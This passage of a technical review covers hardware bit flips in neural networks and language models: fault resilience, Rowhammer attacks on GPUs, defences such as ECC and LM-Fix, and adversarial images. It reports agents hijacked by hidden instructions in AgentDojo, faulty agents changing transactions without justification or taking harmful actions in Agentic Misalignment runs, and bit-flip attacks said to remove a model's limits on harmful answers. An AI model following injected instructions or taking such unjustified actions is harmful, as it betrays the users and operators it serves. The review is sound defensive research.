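Each transformer block contains a projection that expands a token's list of activations, from 3,072 numbers to 16,384 in Phi, and another that contracts it again. Huang and colleagues found that the expanding projection was the most resilient part of the block and the contracting projection was the least resilient. When they injected faults into the contracting projection of the last block, accuracy on BoolQ fell to 76.8% for Phi, 72.1% for DeepSeek and 74.6% for Gemma. Average accuracy for first-token faults throughout these models was between 77.8% and 81.3%.

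They attribute this to the change in size. After an expansion, a single wrong value is one of many thousands, so later sums dilute it. A contraction computes each of a much smaller number of results by adding thousands of values, which concentrates any errors.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, offer a different explanation, which is that normalization comes after the weak projections. Normalization divides a token's activations by a measure of their typical size. Suppose a token has 3,072 activations, all equal to 1, and a flip turns one of them into 32,768. Their root mean square, the measure of size in many recent models, rises from 1 to

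$$\sqrt{\frac{3071\times1^2+32768^2}{3072}}\approx 591.$$

Dividing by 591 shrinks the wrong value to about 55, but it also shrinks every correct value from 1 to 0.0017, so the token loses nearly all of its information. Sun and colleagues could describe normalization as confining errors because it limits the size of the wrong value and treats each token separately, which keeps the damage to one token for a while.

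Xie and colleagues' explanation accounts for more of the evidence. They found that the projection at the end of self-attention was also vulnerable, although it normally leaves the number of activations unchanged. Normalization follows that projection too. A contraction can still increase the vulnerability, and measuring how much each factor contributes would require varying the size and the normalization separately.

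Researchers have reached different conclusions about which layers are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that the last three or four blocks were, because few layers remain to correct an error, but the difference was small. On a set of science questions, Phi scored 81.3% to 82.2% with a fault in one of the first 29 blocks and 80.2% to 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. Xie and colleagues found earlier layers more vulnerable. In Chai and colleagues' tests, the first layer of the larger Llama 3.2 model was by far its most vulnerable, with an error rate near 30%, while GPT2's vulnerable layers were scattered.

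The layers after a fault can either correct the error or spread it, and which effect dominates probably depends on the size of the error. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in float16 activations, whereas Xie and colleagues caused many errors at once and always flipped a high-order bit, in models that multiply 8-bit integers. A layer's position is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to protect it, unless somebody has tested that model with realistic faults.

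### Number formats

Huang and colleagues rank quantized integers as the most resilient format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16, and Sun and colleagues found the same order. This fits how much a flip can change a value, which is a little in integers and far more in float32 and bfloat16 than in float16. Float32 probably does better than bfloat16 because a random flip is half as likely to hit its top exponent bit, which is one bit in 32 rather than one in 16.

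That one bit can explain most of the harm in float16. On BoolQ, Phi scored 84.0% without faults and 62.8% when the top exponent bit of an activation flipped during prefill. If flips in the other 15 bits made no difference on average, the loss over all positions would be

$$\frac{84.0-62.8}{16}\approx1.3\text{ points},$$

which is what Huang and colleagues measured for random flips. (The other positions gave scores between 80.5% and 92.9%, some of them better than without a fault, so the results for individual bits were noisy.)

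Sun and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights, and both kept nearly 100% of their performance after two flips in a weight. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) reports the same pattern in other kinds of neural network. Accuracy collapsed in floating-point networks when about one bit in 100,000 was wrong, while integer networks tolerated considerably more wrong bits.

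Models with integer weights can still fail badly. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit integer weights. Each trial flipped three in every 10,000 bits, or up to 300,000 bits. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) made it practically useless at predicting text. When the researchers replayed flips from some of these 26 trials one by one, they found that flipping a single bit could cause the collapse.

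### Mixtures of experts

To find out whether idle experts make a model more tolerant of faults, Huang and colleagues compared two models from the same Microsoft family, a dense one (which uses all its weights for every token) and a mixture of experts. These are the losses in percentage points:

| Test, stage and fault | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, prefill, computation | 1.12 | 1.30 |
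| Science questions, prefill, memory | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| Science questions, first token, computation | 3.44 | 2.59 |
| Science questions, first token, memory | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ, prefill, computation | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| BoolQ, prefill, memory | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| BoolQ, first token, computation | 4.65 | 3.87 |
| BoolQ, first token, memory | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The mixture-of-experts model lost less performance in all four comparisons with memory faults, but the results for computation faults were mixed. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to masking, because only 20% to 30% of the experts were active during these tests.

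However, each trial had exactly one fault, and the mixture-of-experts model has 41.9 billion weights, 11 times as many as the dense model. If every stored bit is equally likely to flip, the mixture-of-experts model will have 11 times as many memory faults in the same period. On the science questions, its loss per prefill memory fault was about half the dense model's, so its total loss over that period would be about five times as large.

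Sun and colleagues got a different result on multiple-choice questions, where their mixture of experts did slightly worse than a dense model under memory faults. It did better than the dense model on translation and question answering, which require longer outputs. They point out that a multiple-choice question takes only one pass through the model, which sends many tokens to the experts at once. If each token uses two of eight experts, the chance that at least one of ten tokens uses the faulty expert is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. Errors from that expert can then change the router's choices in later blocks. When the model writes a longer answer, each new token has a 25% chance of using the faulty expert.

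Neither study settles which architecture is better. They reached opposite conclusions using the same set of science questions, but one flipped a single bit and the other flipped two. They also tested different models, and Sun and colleagues' mixture of experts came from an individual user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Each study compared one pair of models, so differences in training could easily matter as much as the architecture.

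The router is a weak point in both studies. When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in its weights, the model chose different experts in 78.6% of trials, and at least one output token changed in 47.4% of those. Translation quality fell by only about 2%, so many of the changed tokens probably did little harm. Huang and colleagues found that a single error in the router could severely reduce performance, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights, so random faults will seldom hit it.

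### From faulty reasoning to nonsense

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped a fixed share of all the bits in a model's weights instead of one or two bits. They tested mathematics and programming and sorted the wrong answers into four types: faulty logic in otherwise coherent text, drift between languages, stopping too early, and meaningless tokens. Faulty logic was the most common type at low error rates, and meaningless tokens were the most common at high ones. The change was abrupt in the programming tests, where faulty logic dominated until one bit in a billion was wrong, and above that rate every wrong answer consisted of meaningless tokens.

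To compare these error rates with single-flip experiments, one can convert them into numbers of flips. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits:

| Share of bits flipped | Average number of flips | Flips in a top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 11 | 0.7 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 112 | 7 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 1,120 | 70 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 11 million | 700,000 |

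Programming performance collapses at about the bit-flip rate where a model is almost certain to have several flips in top exponent bits. This fits the single-flip results, in which flips in the top exponent bit caused most of the distorted outputs.

At the lowest error rate, a model with 7 billion weights would have had about one flip across the ten trials that Wen and colleagues ran per setting, so about nine runs in ten would have had none. Most of the faulty logic at that rate must therefore be the model's ordinary mistakes. Their finding that small numbers of errors mainly disturb reasoning is plausible, given the subtly wrong answers in Sun and colleagues' study, but the results at the lowest error rates are weak evidence for it.

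The comparison of components has a similar problem. Self-attention and the large blocks that expand and contract the activations failed at lower error rates than the table that converts tokens into numbers. But those large blocks hold over 60% of the weights, so the same error rate flips more bits in them.

### When the faulty model is an agent

In all these experiments, the trial ends with the model's answer. An agent can see the result of a faulty action and try again, or it can act on a mistake before anyone notices. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested agents in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, using 6,814 runs of 218 tasks, more than 4,300 of them with a fault. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one random weight and left the weight corrupted until the task ended. The agent's tools and environment worked normally.

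The tasks came from three collections. In HomeBench, an agent has to control devices in a smart home. In AgentDojo, agents do office-style tasks, and the data they read contains hidden hostile instructions. Agentic Misalignment consists of situations where a model could choose a harmful action. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and two others of similar size served as comparisons.

Rubey and colleagues describe two obvious kinds of error in AgentDojo. In a malformed tool call, the agent sends a tool a request in a form it cannot accept. In a token storm, the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit.

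| Model | Runs with a token storm | Recovery from token storms | Recovery from malformed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 3.3% |

Recovery here means the agent still completed the user's task. Some agents detected that the intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the failed call with the tool's specification and fixed the mismatch. An experiment that stopped at the first output would have counted all of these cases as failures.

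Agents never recovered from token storms, partly because of AgentDojo's rules. A storm contains no valid action, so the program treats the agent as stuck and ends the run. Another try might not help, because the faulty weight would still be there.

Faults also made the agents more expensive to run, raising the average number of output tokens by 38.0% across the three collections. On HomeBench, the average rose by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 per run, while accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. A few runs with token storms account for 96% of the extra tokens. Without those runs' extra tokens, the increase across the three collections would be about 1.5%. Rubey and colleagues present the extra tokens as the result of agents recovering from faults, but no agent in AgentDojo recovered from a token storm.

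The more worrying errors are fluent and correctly formatted. In examples from Rubey and colleagues, one agent misinterpreted a number, another changed a transaction without justification, and a third escalated a matter to the wrong recipient. A check for malformed calls or repeated tokens would miss all three. Rubey and colleagues leave the question of how often such errors occur to later work.

### One bad fault behind a steady average

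Random bit flips hardly changed how often attacks using AgentDojo's hidden instructions succeeded. With Qwen3.6-27B, the attack success rate was 32.7% in clean runs and 32.5% in faulty ones. The rate rose from 2.6% to 3.0% with Qwen3.8-27B and fell from 51.3% to 49.7% with Granite. Rubey and colleagues counted only cases in which the agent had completed the user's task both with and without a fault, so that broken runs would not distort the comparison.

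They then chose one fault, a pair of flipped bits that had let an attack succeed, and repeated it on all the AgentDojo cases. Attack success rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in the cases involving the messaging service Slack. The agent completed 58% of its ordinary tasks with the fault and 56% without it, so its task performance would have given operators no reason to suspect a problem.

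An average over random faults can easily hide an effect like this. If one fault in 100 raised attack success by 12 points and the other 99 did nothing, the average would rise by 0.12 points, which is smaller than any difference in the main experiment.

Even if one comparison used all the faulty and clean runs, the 95% margin on a difference between rates near 30% would be about 2.4 points. The small changes in attack success are therefore compatible with no average effect, or with a small one in either direction. The 4.2-point drop on HomeBench is more likely to be real, since the margin would be about 3 points if that collection had half of the runs.

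The rise from 31% to 43% is harder to judge. If each figure came from 100 independent cases, the margin of error on the difference would be 13 points, so the 12-point rise could be chance. With 500 cases each, the margin would be 6 points and chance would be unlikely to explain the rise. The increase in the Slack cases is so large that even 20 cases on each side would probably rule out chance, although it is also the most striking result from one part of the collection. Rubey and colleagues picked a fault that had already caused harm, so the replay is evidence that a dangerous fault can exist, but not of how common such faults are.

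In Agentic Misalignment, Qwen3.6-27B took harmful actions in 33.3% of clean runs and 42.2% of faulty ones, while the rates for the other two models fell slightly. The percentages for Qwen3.6-27B would fit 54 clean runs and 90 faulty ones. With that many runs, the margin of error for the difference would be about 16 points, so the increase could be chance. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

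### Protections and what they cost

Huang and colleagues tested four protections that need only software changes. FT2 is another software method, while Xie and colleagues' ReaLM requires extra circuits on the chip.

| Protection | Measured benefit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers in the contracting projections | Accuracy with a fault rises by 1.3 to 2.4 points | Accuracy without a fault falls by 0.8 to 1.1 points |
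| Checksums on selected multiplications | Prevents 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss | Covers about 31% of the multiplication work |
| Producing the first token twice | Detects 82% of harmful faults | First token takes 3.4% longer |
| More worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy with a fault rises from 78.5% to 81.8% | A longer prompt to process |
| FT2: limiting extreme activations | 92.9% fewer silent errors | 3.4% more running time |
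| ReaLM: correcting only serious errors | Cuts the damage to text prediction by 98% | 1.4% more circuit area, 1.8% more power |

Using integers in the weakest layers is a poor bargain when faults are rare. On the science questions, Phi lost 0.81 points in every fault-free run and gained 1.25 points when a fault occurred. If $p$ is the share of answers with a fault, the protection pays only when

$$1.25\,p>0.81\,(1-p),$$

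which requires $p$ to exceed 39%. On BoolQ, the threshold is 31%. Ordinary hardware comes nowhere near such rates.

The selective checksums avoid that problem because they don't change the calculation when there is no error. They use the method that ByteDance applies in training, but only on projections that don't increase the number of activations. Huang and colleagues estimated the overhead by counting arithmetic operations. The actual slowdown could differ because checksums also require reading more data from memory.

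A system can check for faults by producing the first token twice and restarting the answer if the two tokens differ. This works for a brief computation fault, but a wrong weight or a KV cache corrupted during prefill could give the same wrong token both times.

FT2 records the largest and smallest activations in certain layers while the model produces its first token. It then widens that range and, for later tokens, resets any value outside it to the nearest limit. Older methods learned the limits in advance from training data, which took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on one GPU for the models that Sun, Zhu and colleagues studied. Many of those methods also replaced extreme values with zero, which is risky in language models because some of their correct activations are very large. FT2's main weakness is that it leaves the first token unprotected, which is reasonable for long answers but not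 for multiple-choice questions.

ReaLM's circuits use checksums to estimate the size and frequency of errors, and trigger a correction only when the pattern is likely to affect the output. Tolerating small errors lets the chip run at a lower voltage, and Xie and colleagues report energy savings of up to 35.8% compared with earlier methods.

FT2 and ReaLM both assume that ECC protects memory, so neither study tested the two-bit weight faults that Rubey and colleagues injected into agents. Common ECC would detect such a fault, and reloading the weights would then remove it. Where memory has no ECC, a program could stop an agent that keeps repeating one token, then reload the model and try again. That should prevent most of the extra output that Rubey and colleagues measured, but it would not stop an agent that confidently changes the wrong transaction.

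## Bit flips chosen by an attacker

Rubey and colleagues flipped bits at random and came across the pair that made their agent easier to hijack. An attacker could search for such bits and then flip them on purpose. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that the second step, flipping bits on purpose, is possible on a graphics card. They were the first to flip bits in the memory of a discrete Nvidia GPU just by running a program on it.

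The technique, called Rowhammer, dates from 2014 and at first worked only on main memory. A memory cell stores a bit as an electrical charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every cell many times a second. If a program reads some rows of cells very often between refreshes, neighbouring rows can lose enough charge to flip a bit. Modern chips are designed to detect this and refresh the threatened rows early, but the Toronto team got past that protection.

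They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with a type of memory called GDDR6, and found eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory (banks) they tested. They assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU, that ECC is off, and that the attacker can influence where the victim's model sits in memory. The victims were five image classifiers with float16 weights, which sort pictures into 1,000 classes:

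| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the lowest fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

Guessing would give 0.1%, so one flip made each model useless. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per flip. In each attempt, the researchers moved the model a random distance in memory so that the flip hit a different weight, which they did not choose. The bit position stayed the same because a float16 weight always starts at an even-numbered byte, so a given memory cell holds the same bit of whichever weight lands there. Of the four flips they tried, two lined up with the top exponent bit and two with fraction bits. With one of the harmful flips, eight attempts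 were enough to destroy over 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

None of the flips fell on the top exponent bit of a float32 weight, though Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find one that did. They told Nvidia about the problem in January 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Nvidia confirmed the findings and pointed its customers to ECC.

### Choosing the bit and choosing the weight

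Researchers simulated the attack six years before *GPUHammer* demonstrated it on real hardware. At the time, some evidence supported the old belief that neural networks tolerate damage. In one experiment, an image classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights.

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied how much harm an attacker could do by choosing a single bit to flip. They tested 19 image classifiers with float32 weights. In the eight smallest, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and in the larger ones they tested samples. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. In nearly every model, 40% to 50% of the weights were vulnerable.

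The harm almost always came from a 0 changing to a 1 in a weight's exponent, especially in the top bit, which is 0 in most weights. In the five models where Hong and colleagues compared the two directions of flip, no change from 1 to 0 did comparable harm.

The activation function protected about half the weights. It replaces negative results with zero, which usually removes the effect of a negative weight that has become huge. When the researchers swapped in a function that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights in a small digit classifier rose from 50% to 99%. Doubling the width of the layers did not change the vulnerable share, and neither did common training techniques that keep weights small.

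For VGG16, their figures give the chance that one flip costs more than 10% of the accuracy:

| What the attacker can choose | Chance of success per flip |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% |
| The bit position | 42% |
| The bit position and the weight | Almost 100% |

The Toronto attack belongs in the middle row. With a 42% chance of success per attempt, eight attempts would have about a 99% chance of at least one success. An attacker gains little by also choosing the weight in a floating-point model, because vulnerable weights are so common.

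### Thirteen bits out of 93 million

Weights stored as 8-bit integers are much harder to ruin by chance, because no flip can make them enormous. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They then used gradients, which normally guide training, to look for the flips that would increase the loss most. Their method tests the leading candidates, keeps the most harmful flip and repeats the search. Thirteen flips chosen this way reduced accuracy from 69.5% to about 0.1%.

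If $k$ of a model's $N$ bits are critical, a random flip hits one of them with probability $k/N$. The chance that $n$ random flips hit at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^n\approx\frac{nk}{N},$$

where the approximation holds as long as the result is small. This ResNet-18 has 93,516,096 bits of weights, so for the 13 bits that the search found,

$$\frac{k}{N}=\frac{13}{93{,}516{,}096}\approx\frac{1}{7.2\text{ million}}.$$

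A hundred random flips would hit one of the 13 bits about once in 72,000 experiments, and the other 12 would still be unflipped. In the floating-point VGG16, by contrast, 100 random flips would have a 73% chance of hitting at least one bit that does serious harm by itself.

The ratio of one in 7.2 million probably makes critical bits look too rare. The 13 bits are one set that works, and many other sets probably exist, since repeated searches on similar networks needed different numbers of flips. The random test can't show how many critical bits there are, because 100 flips without serious harm are still consistent with up to 2.8 million bits that would each ruin the network if flipped alone.

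Integer weights protect a network much better against random bit flips than against flips chosen by an attacker. Rakin and colleagues report that flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight can ruin the floating-point version of ResNet-18. In the 8-bit integer version, random flips were almost harmless, but an attacker who knew the weights needed only 13 flips to ruin the network.

### Number formats, model sizes and architectures

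The same search on four networks with 8-bit weights gave similar results for each. These are medians of five trials:

| Network | Bits of weights | Flips needed to reduce accuracy below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 11 |

Rakin and colleagues conclude that larger ResNets need fewer flips. Their other experiment, on small pictures in ten classes, points the other way. There they varied both the depth of the network and the number of bits per weight, and counted the flips needed to bring accuracy down almost to guessing. The medians are:

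| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| ResNet-32 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| ResNet-44 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| ResNet-56 | 18 | 17 | 21 |

Deeper networks withstood more bit flips here, and the number of bits per weight had no consistent effect. Trials varied a lot (from 6 to 22 flips for the 8-bit ResNet-44), so a difference between 13 and 11 flips means little. AlexNet may be somewhat more resistant than the ResNets, but it also differs from them in size and layout.

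The damage also depends on which layers the attacker can reach. In a VGG16 trained on the small images, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.6%. Errors in the first layer can grow as they pass through later layers.

Real memory further limits which bits an attacker can flip. A cell that Rowhammer can flip usually flips in only one direction, so the attacker needs a harmful bit that matches both the cell's position and its direction. *DeepHammer* (2020) searched only among bits that the target memory could flip. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that the attack still needed only 2 to 24 flips on 11 architectures. MobileNet V2, a compact network designed for phones, lost over 75% of its accuracy after two flips, while a ResNet needed more than 20. That is a larger gap between architectures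 than Rakin and colleagues found.

Language models seem to be at least as fragile, despite being much larger. Karamat and colleagues cite an attack, GenBFA, that cut the score of an 8-bit Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights from 67.3% to 0% with three flips. In their own tests, one flip chosen by the same method cut an 8-bit Llama 3.2 model's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, from 61% to 3.2%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the damaged model had probably stopped giving usable answers. An 8-bit model of similar size kept nearly all its performance when Sun and colleagues flipped two random bits in a weight.

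Part of the reason may be that some language models depend heavily on a few individual weights, which Yu and colleagues named "super weights". A follow-up, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), places them in the contracting projections, the part of the transformer block that Huang and colleagues found least resilient to random faults. If the model needs such a weight to be large, a flip that shrinks it could do great harm, whereas in the image classifiers only flips that enlarged a weight did. However, a model can depend on these weights without being controlled by them. In the follow-up, training only the super weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, with all the others frozen, failed.

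An attacker may also prefer a model that still seems to work. Hong and colleagues found single flips that made a classifier mislabel one particular picture while its overall accuracy fell by less than 5%. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that used 5 to 25 flips to remove the developer's limits on harmful answers from a language model.

None of these comparisons includes a mixture of experts or a state-space model. In a mixture of experts, the router would be an obvious target, because its small size makes random faults less likely to hit it but doesn't protect it from an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

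### The 2026 attacks and the limits of ECC

Three teams published stronger GPU attacks in April 2026, and a fourth attack, GPUThor, followed later in the year. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the number of flips that each produced on an RTX A6000 without ECC:

| Attack | Flips per memory bank | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 2.0 | Ruined accuracy of image classifiers |
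| GeForge | 2.2 | Control of the computer, if its IOMMU is off |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Control of the computer, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | Control of the computer, if its IOMMU is off |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Crashes and control of the computer, even with ECC on |

The newer attacks corrupt the tables that record where the GPU's data is stored, rather than the model's weights. This is more serious for the model's owner, because an intruder who controls the whole computer can read or replace the model without flipping any of its bits. The IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory that a device such as a GPU can reach, is off by default on most computers, according to the Russian magazine Xakep's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026).

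ECC was a good answer to GPUHammer because the flips were so sparse. On these cards it probably works on groups of 16 bytes, and only groups with two or more flips defeat the repair. If $n$ flips fall at random among $W$ groups, the number of groups with two flips is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2W}.$$

The four banks that GPUHammer attacked contain about 34 million groups. With eight flips, the expected number of double flips is about 0.000001. GPUThor produced about 94,000 flips in four banks of an RTX A5000, which contain 17 million groups. The formula predicts about 265 double flips for that attack. It produced 306, along with two triple flips, which can pass through ECC unnoticed. The number of double flips increases with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that causes a hundred times as many flips produces ten thousand times as many double flips.

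With ECC switched on, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. If a reset takes 18 minutes, as it can in a cloud data centre, the card is out of service nearly 23% of the time. They also took control of the computer with ECC on, either by causing a triple flip or by using the 10 milliseconds or so that the GPU keeps running after it detects a double flip. They did not try to lower a model's accuracy with ECC on. Because ECC repairs single flips, an attacker would need several flips in useful positions within the same 16 bytes, which leaves far fewer weights to choose from.

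GPUThor worked on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, which all have GDDR6 memory and belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, introduced in 2020. The team found no flips on the newer Ada cards they tried, or on an A30, which uses HBM instead of GDDR6. The GPUHammer team had found none on an A100, which also uses HBM.

These negative results are weak evidence of safety. The Toronto researchers went from eight flips in 2025 to about 57,000 in 2026 by improving their method, on the same model of card and in the same number of banks. Neither study tested the H100, the GPU used to train Llama 3. Its memory chips have an additional built-in error-correcting code, which would hide single flips from anyone looking for them.

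ECC still stops most of these attacks with fairly little overhead. In the GPUHammer tests, it took up 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. Codes that repair more flips need more storage and bandwidth. An operator could also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though on these cards the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Giving each customer a separate GPU or separate memory channels prevents one customer from damaging another's model, but it makes sharing less flexible and doesn't stop a customer from attacking the computer itself.

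### Making the model harder to damage

Hong and colleagues propose storing weights with few bits so that a flipped bit can't produce a huge value. In the digit classifiers, this cut the share of vulnerable weights from 50% to between 1% and 2%. But it helps little against a patient attacker, as Rakin and colleagues showed with their 13 flips, and going from eight bits to four brought no further gain.

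The other measure is to cap activations. Using an activation function whose output never exceeds 6 reduced the vulnerable share of AlexNet's weights from 47% to 3%, and most flips then caused a relative drop in accuracy of less than 10%. But even in the smaller of the two AlexNets tested, 3% is 75,000 weights, and an attacker who can flip several bits has many combinations to try. Hong and colleagues say that neither measure stops hardware attacks in general, and both often require retraining the model from scratch.

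Rakin and colleagues trained a network on the bit flips that harmed it most, by analogy with training on altered images, but it did not become more robust. They suggest that, with 93 million bits to choose from, an attacker can always find others to flip.

### Detecting and repairing the damage

Another approach is to let the flips happen and undo them quickly. LM-Fix, by Tahmasivand and colleagues, gives the model a fixed test text after each user's prompt and compares the numbers in its final layer with a stored record. Healthy weights reproduce the record exactly. The researchers made 500,000 random single flips in each of ten language models:

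| Length of the test text | Flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 65.8% to 96.7% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

Most of the missed flips were in low-order bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. After an alarm, LM-Fix finds the damaged weights and recalculates them from extra stored data, which takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. This repair was over 100 times faster than reloading the model.

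LM-Fix also detected every one of the chosen attacks in a test on one Llama model, with 5 to 25 flips each. But it would almost always detect that many random flips too. A 200-token test misses about 3% of random flips in that model, so five would all escape only about once in 50 million tries. The attackers in this test also did not know about LM-Fix. As Karamat and colleagues point out, a fixed test text may leave some parts of the model unused, and an adaptive attack could look for harmful bits there. A mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of experts might have many such parts, but all ten models tested were dense.

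Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that operators could save time by running the check only every few minutes, because the GPUHammer team took about 30 hours per bank to find a usable flip. But an attacker can do that search in advance. Once the GPUHammer team had their flips, 50 attempts on a model averaged 36 seconds each, so a model could give wrong answers for several minutes before the next check.

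BitFlipScope, by Karamat and colleagues, is for cases where the operator knows that something is wrong but not where. It slightly strengthens and weakens the contribution of each transformer block in turn and measures the loss. In a damaged block, weakening the contribution improves the model and strengthening it makes things much worse. BitFlipScope then switches that block off. The results on MMLU, without a clean copy of the model, were:

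| Model | Undamaged | After one chosen flip | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

A transformer evidently works much better with a block missing than with a block corrupted, because the residual stream carries the earlier layers' results past the missing block. With a clean copy, BitFlipScope restored the damaged weights and full accuracy. The tests covered four places in each model, all with flips that caused a collapse. The method relies on changes in the loss on test questions, so it would miss a flip that removes a safety limit without changing that loss.

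## Image classifiers of different architectures on altered inputs

A classifier can also fail when its weights are correct but the input image has been altered. Since about 2021, researchers have disagreed over whether transformers handle altered images better than convolutional networks do. Much of the early evidence came from models that also differed in size, training data and training method, any of which could have caused the differences attributed to architecture.

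### Attacks, corruptions and gradual shifts

When researchers test adversarial examples, they usually limit how much the attacker may change each colour value in the picture, and call the limit ε. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in total, each on a scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual limit is ε = 4/255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to four steps, a change that people can hardly see.

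Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier $f$ gets right under every allowed change. For $n$ pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \max_j|\delta_j|\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

Experimenters cannot test every possible change to an image, so they run an attack and measure the share of images the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

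Common corruptions are changes to an image, such as noise and blur, that occur without an attacker. ImageNet-C, a test used in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) and many other studies, applies 15 of them at five levels of severity. Other tests change images gradually, by making snow heavier or turning a photograph into a cartoon.

For corruptions and shifts, researchers often report the relative corruption error, which measures how much accuracy a classifier loses compared with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If $E_s$ is the classifier's error rate at severity $s$, and $E_0$ its error rate on unaltered pictures, the relative corruption error is

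$$\frac{\sum_s (E_s-E_0)}{\sum_s (E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_0^{\text{AlexNet}})}.$$

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of unaltered pictures wrong, and 15%, 20% and 30% wrong at three severities of corruption. Its error rate rises by 5, 10 and 20 points, which add up to 35. If AlexNet's increases add up to 70, the classifier's relative corruption error is 35/70, or 0.5. A second classifier that gets 30% wrong on unaltered pictures and at every severity would have a perfect score of 0, although its error rate is never lower than the first classifier's.

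### How tiny changes add up

A simple classifier shows why an attacker needs only tiny changes. Suppose it takes 1,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, and adds the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". A certain picture scores 5, so the classifier labels it "cat".

The attacker now lowers every value that has a weight of +1 by 0.01, and raises every value that has a weight of −1 by the same amount. Each change takes 0.01 off the total. Together they take off 10, the score falls to −5, and the answer becomes "dog". In general, changes of up to ε can move the score by

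$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|,$$

where the $w_i$ are the weights.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each of the 1,000 values moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically moves by about $0.01\times\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.3, which is far too little to change the answer. Choosing the directions moves the score further, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of values and is about 388 for a picture with 150,528 values.

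Many neural networks behave roughly linearly when their input changes slightly. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses this by calculating which direction for each pixel value would increase the loss, moving every value a small step that way, pulling back any value that has moved more than ε from its original, and repeating. The main defence, adversarial training, generates such examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Convolutional networks and transformers both consist largely of weighted sums, so there is little reason to expect either to be immune.

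### The dispute over transformers

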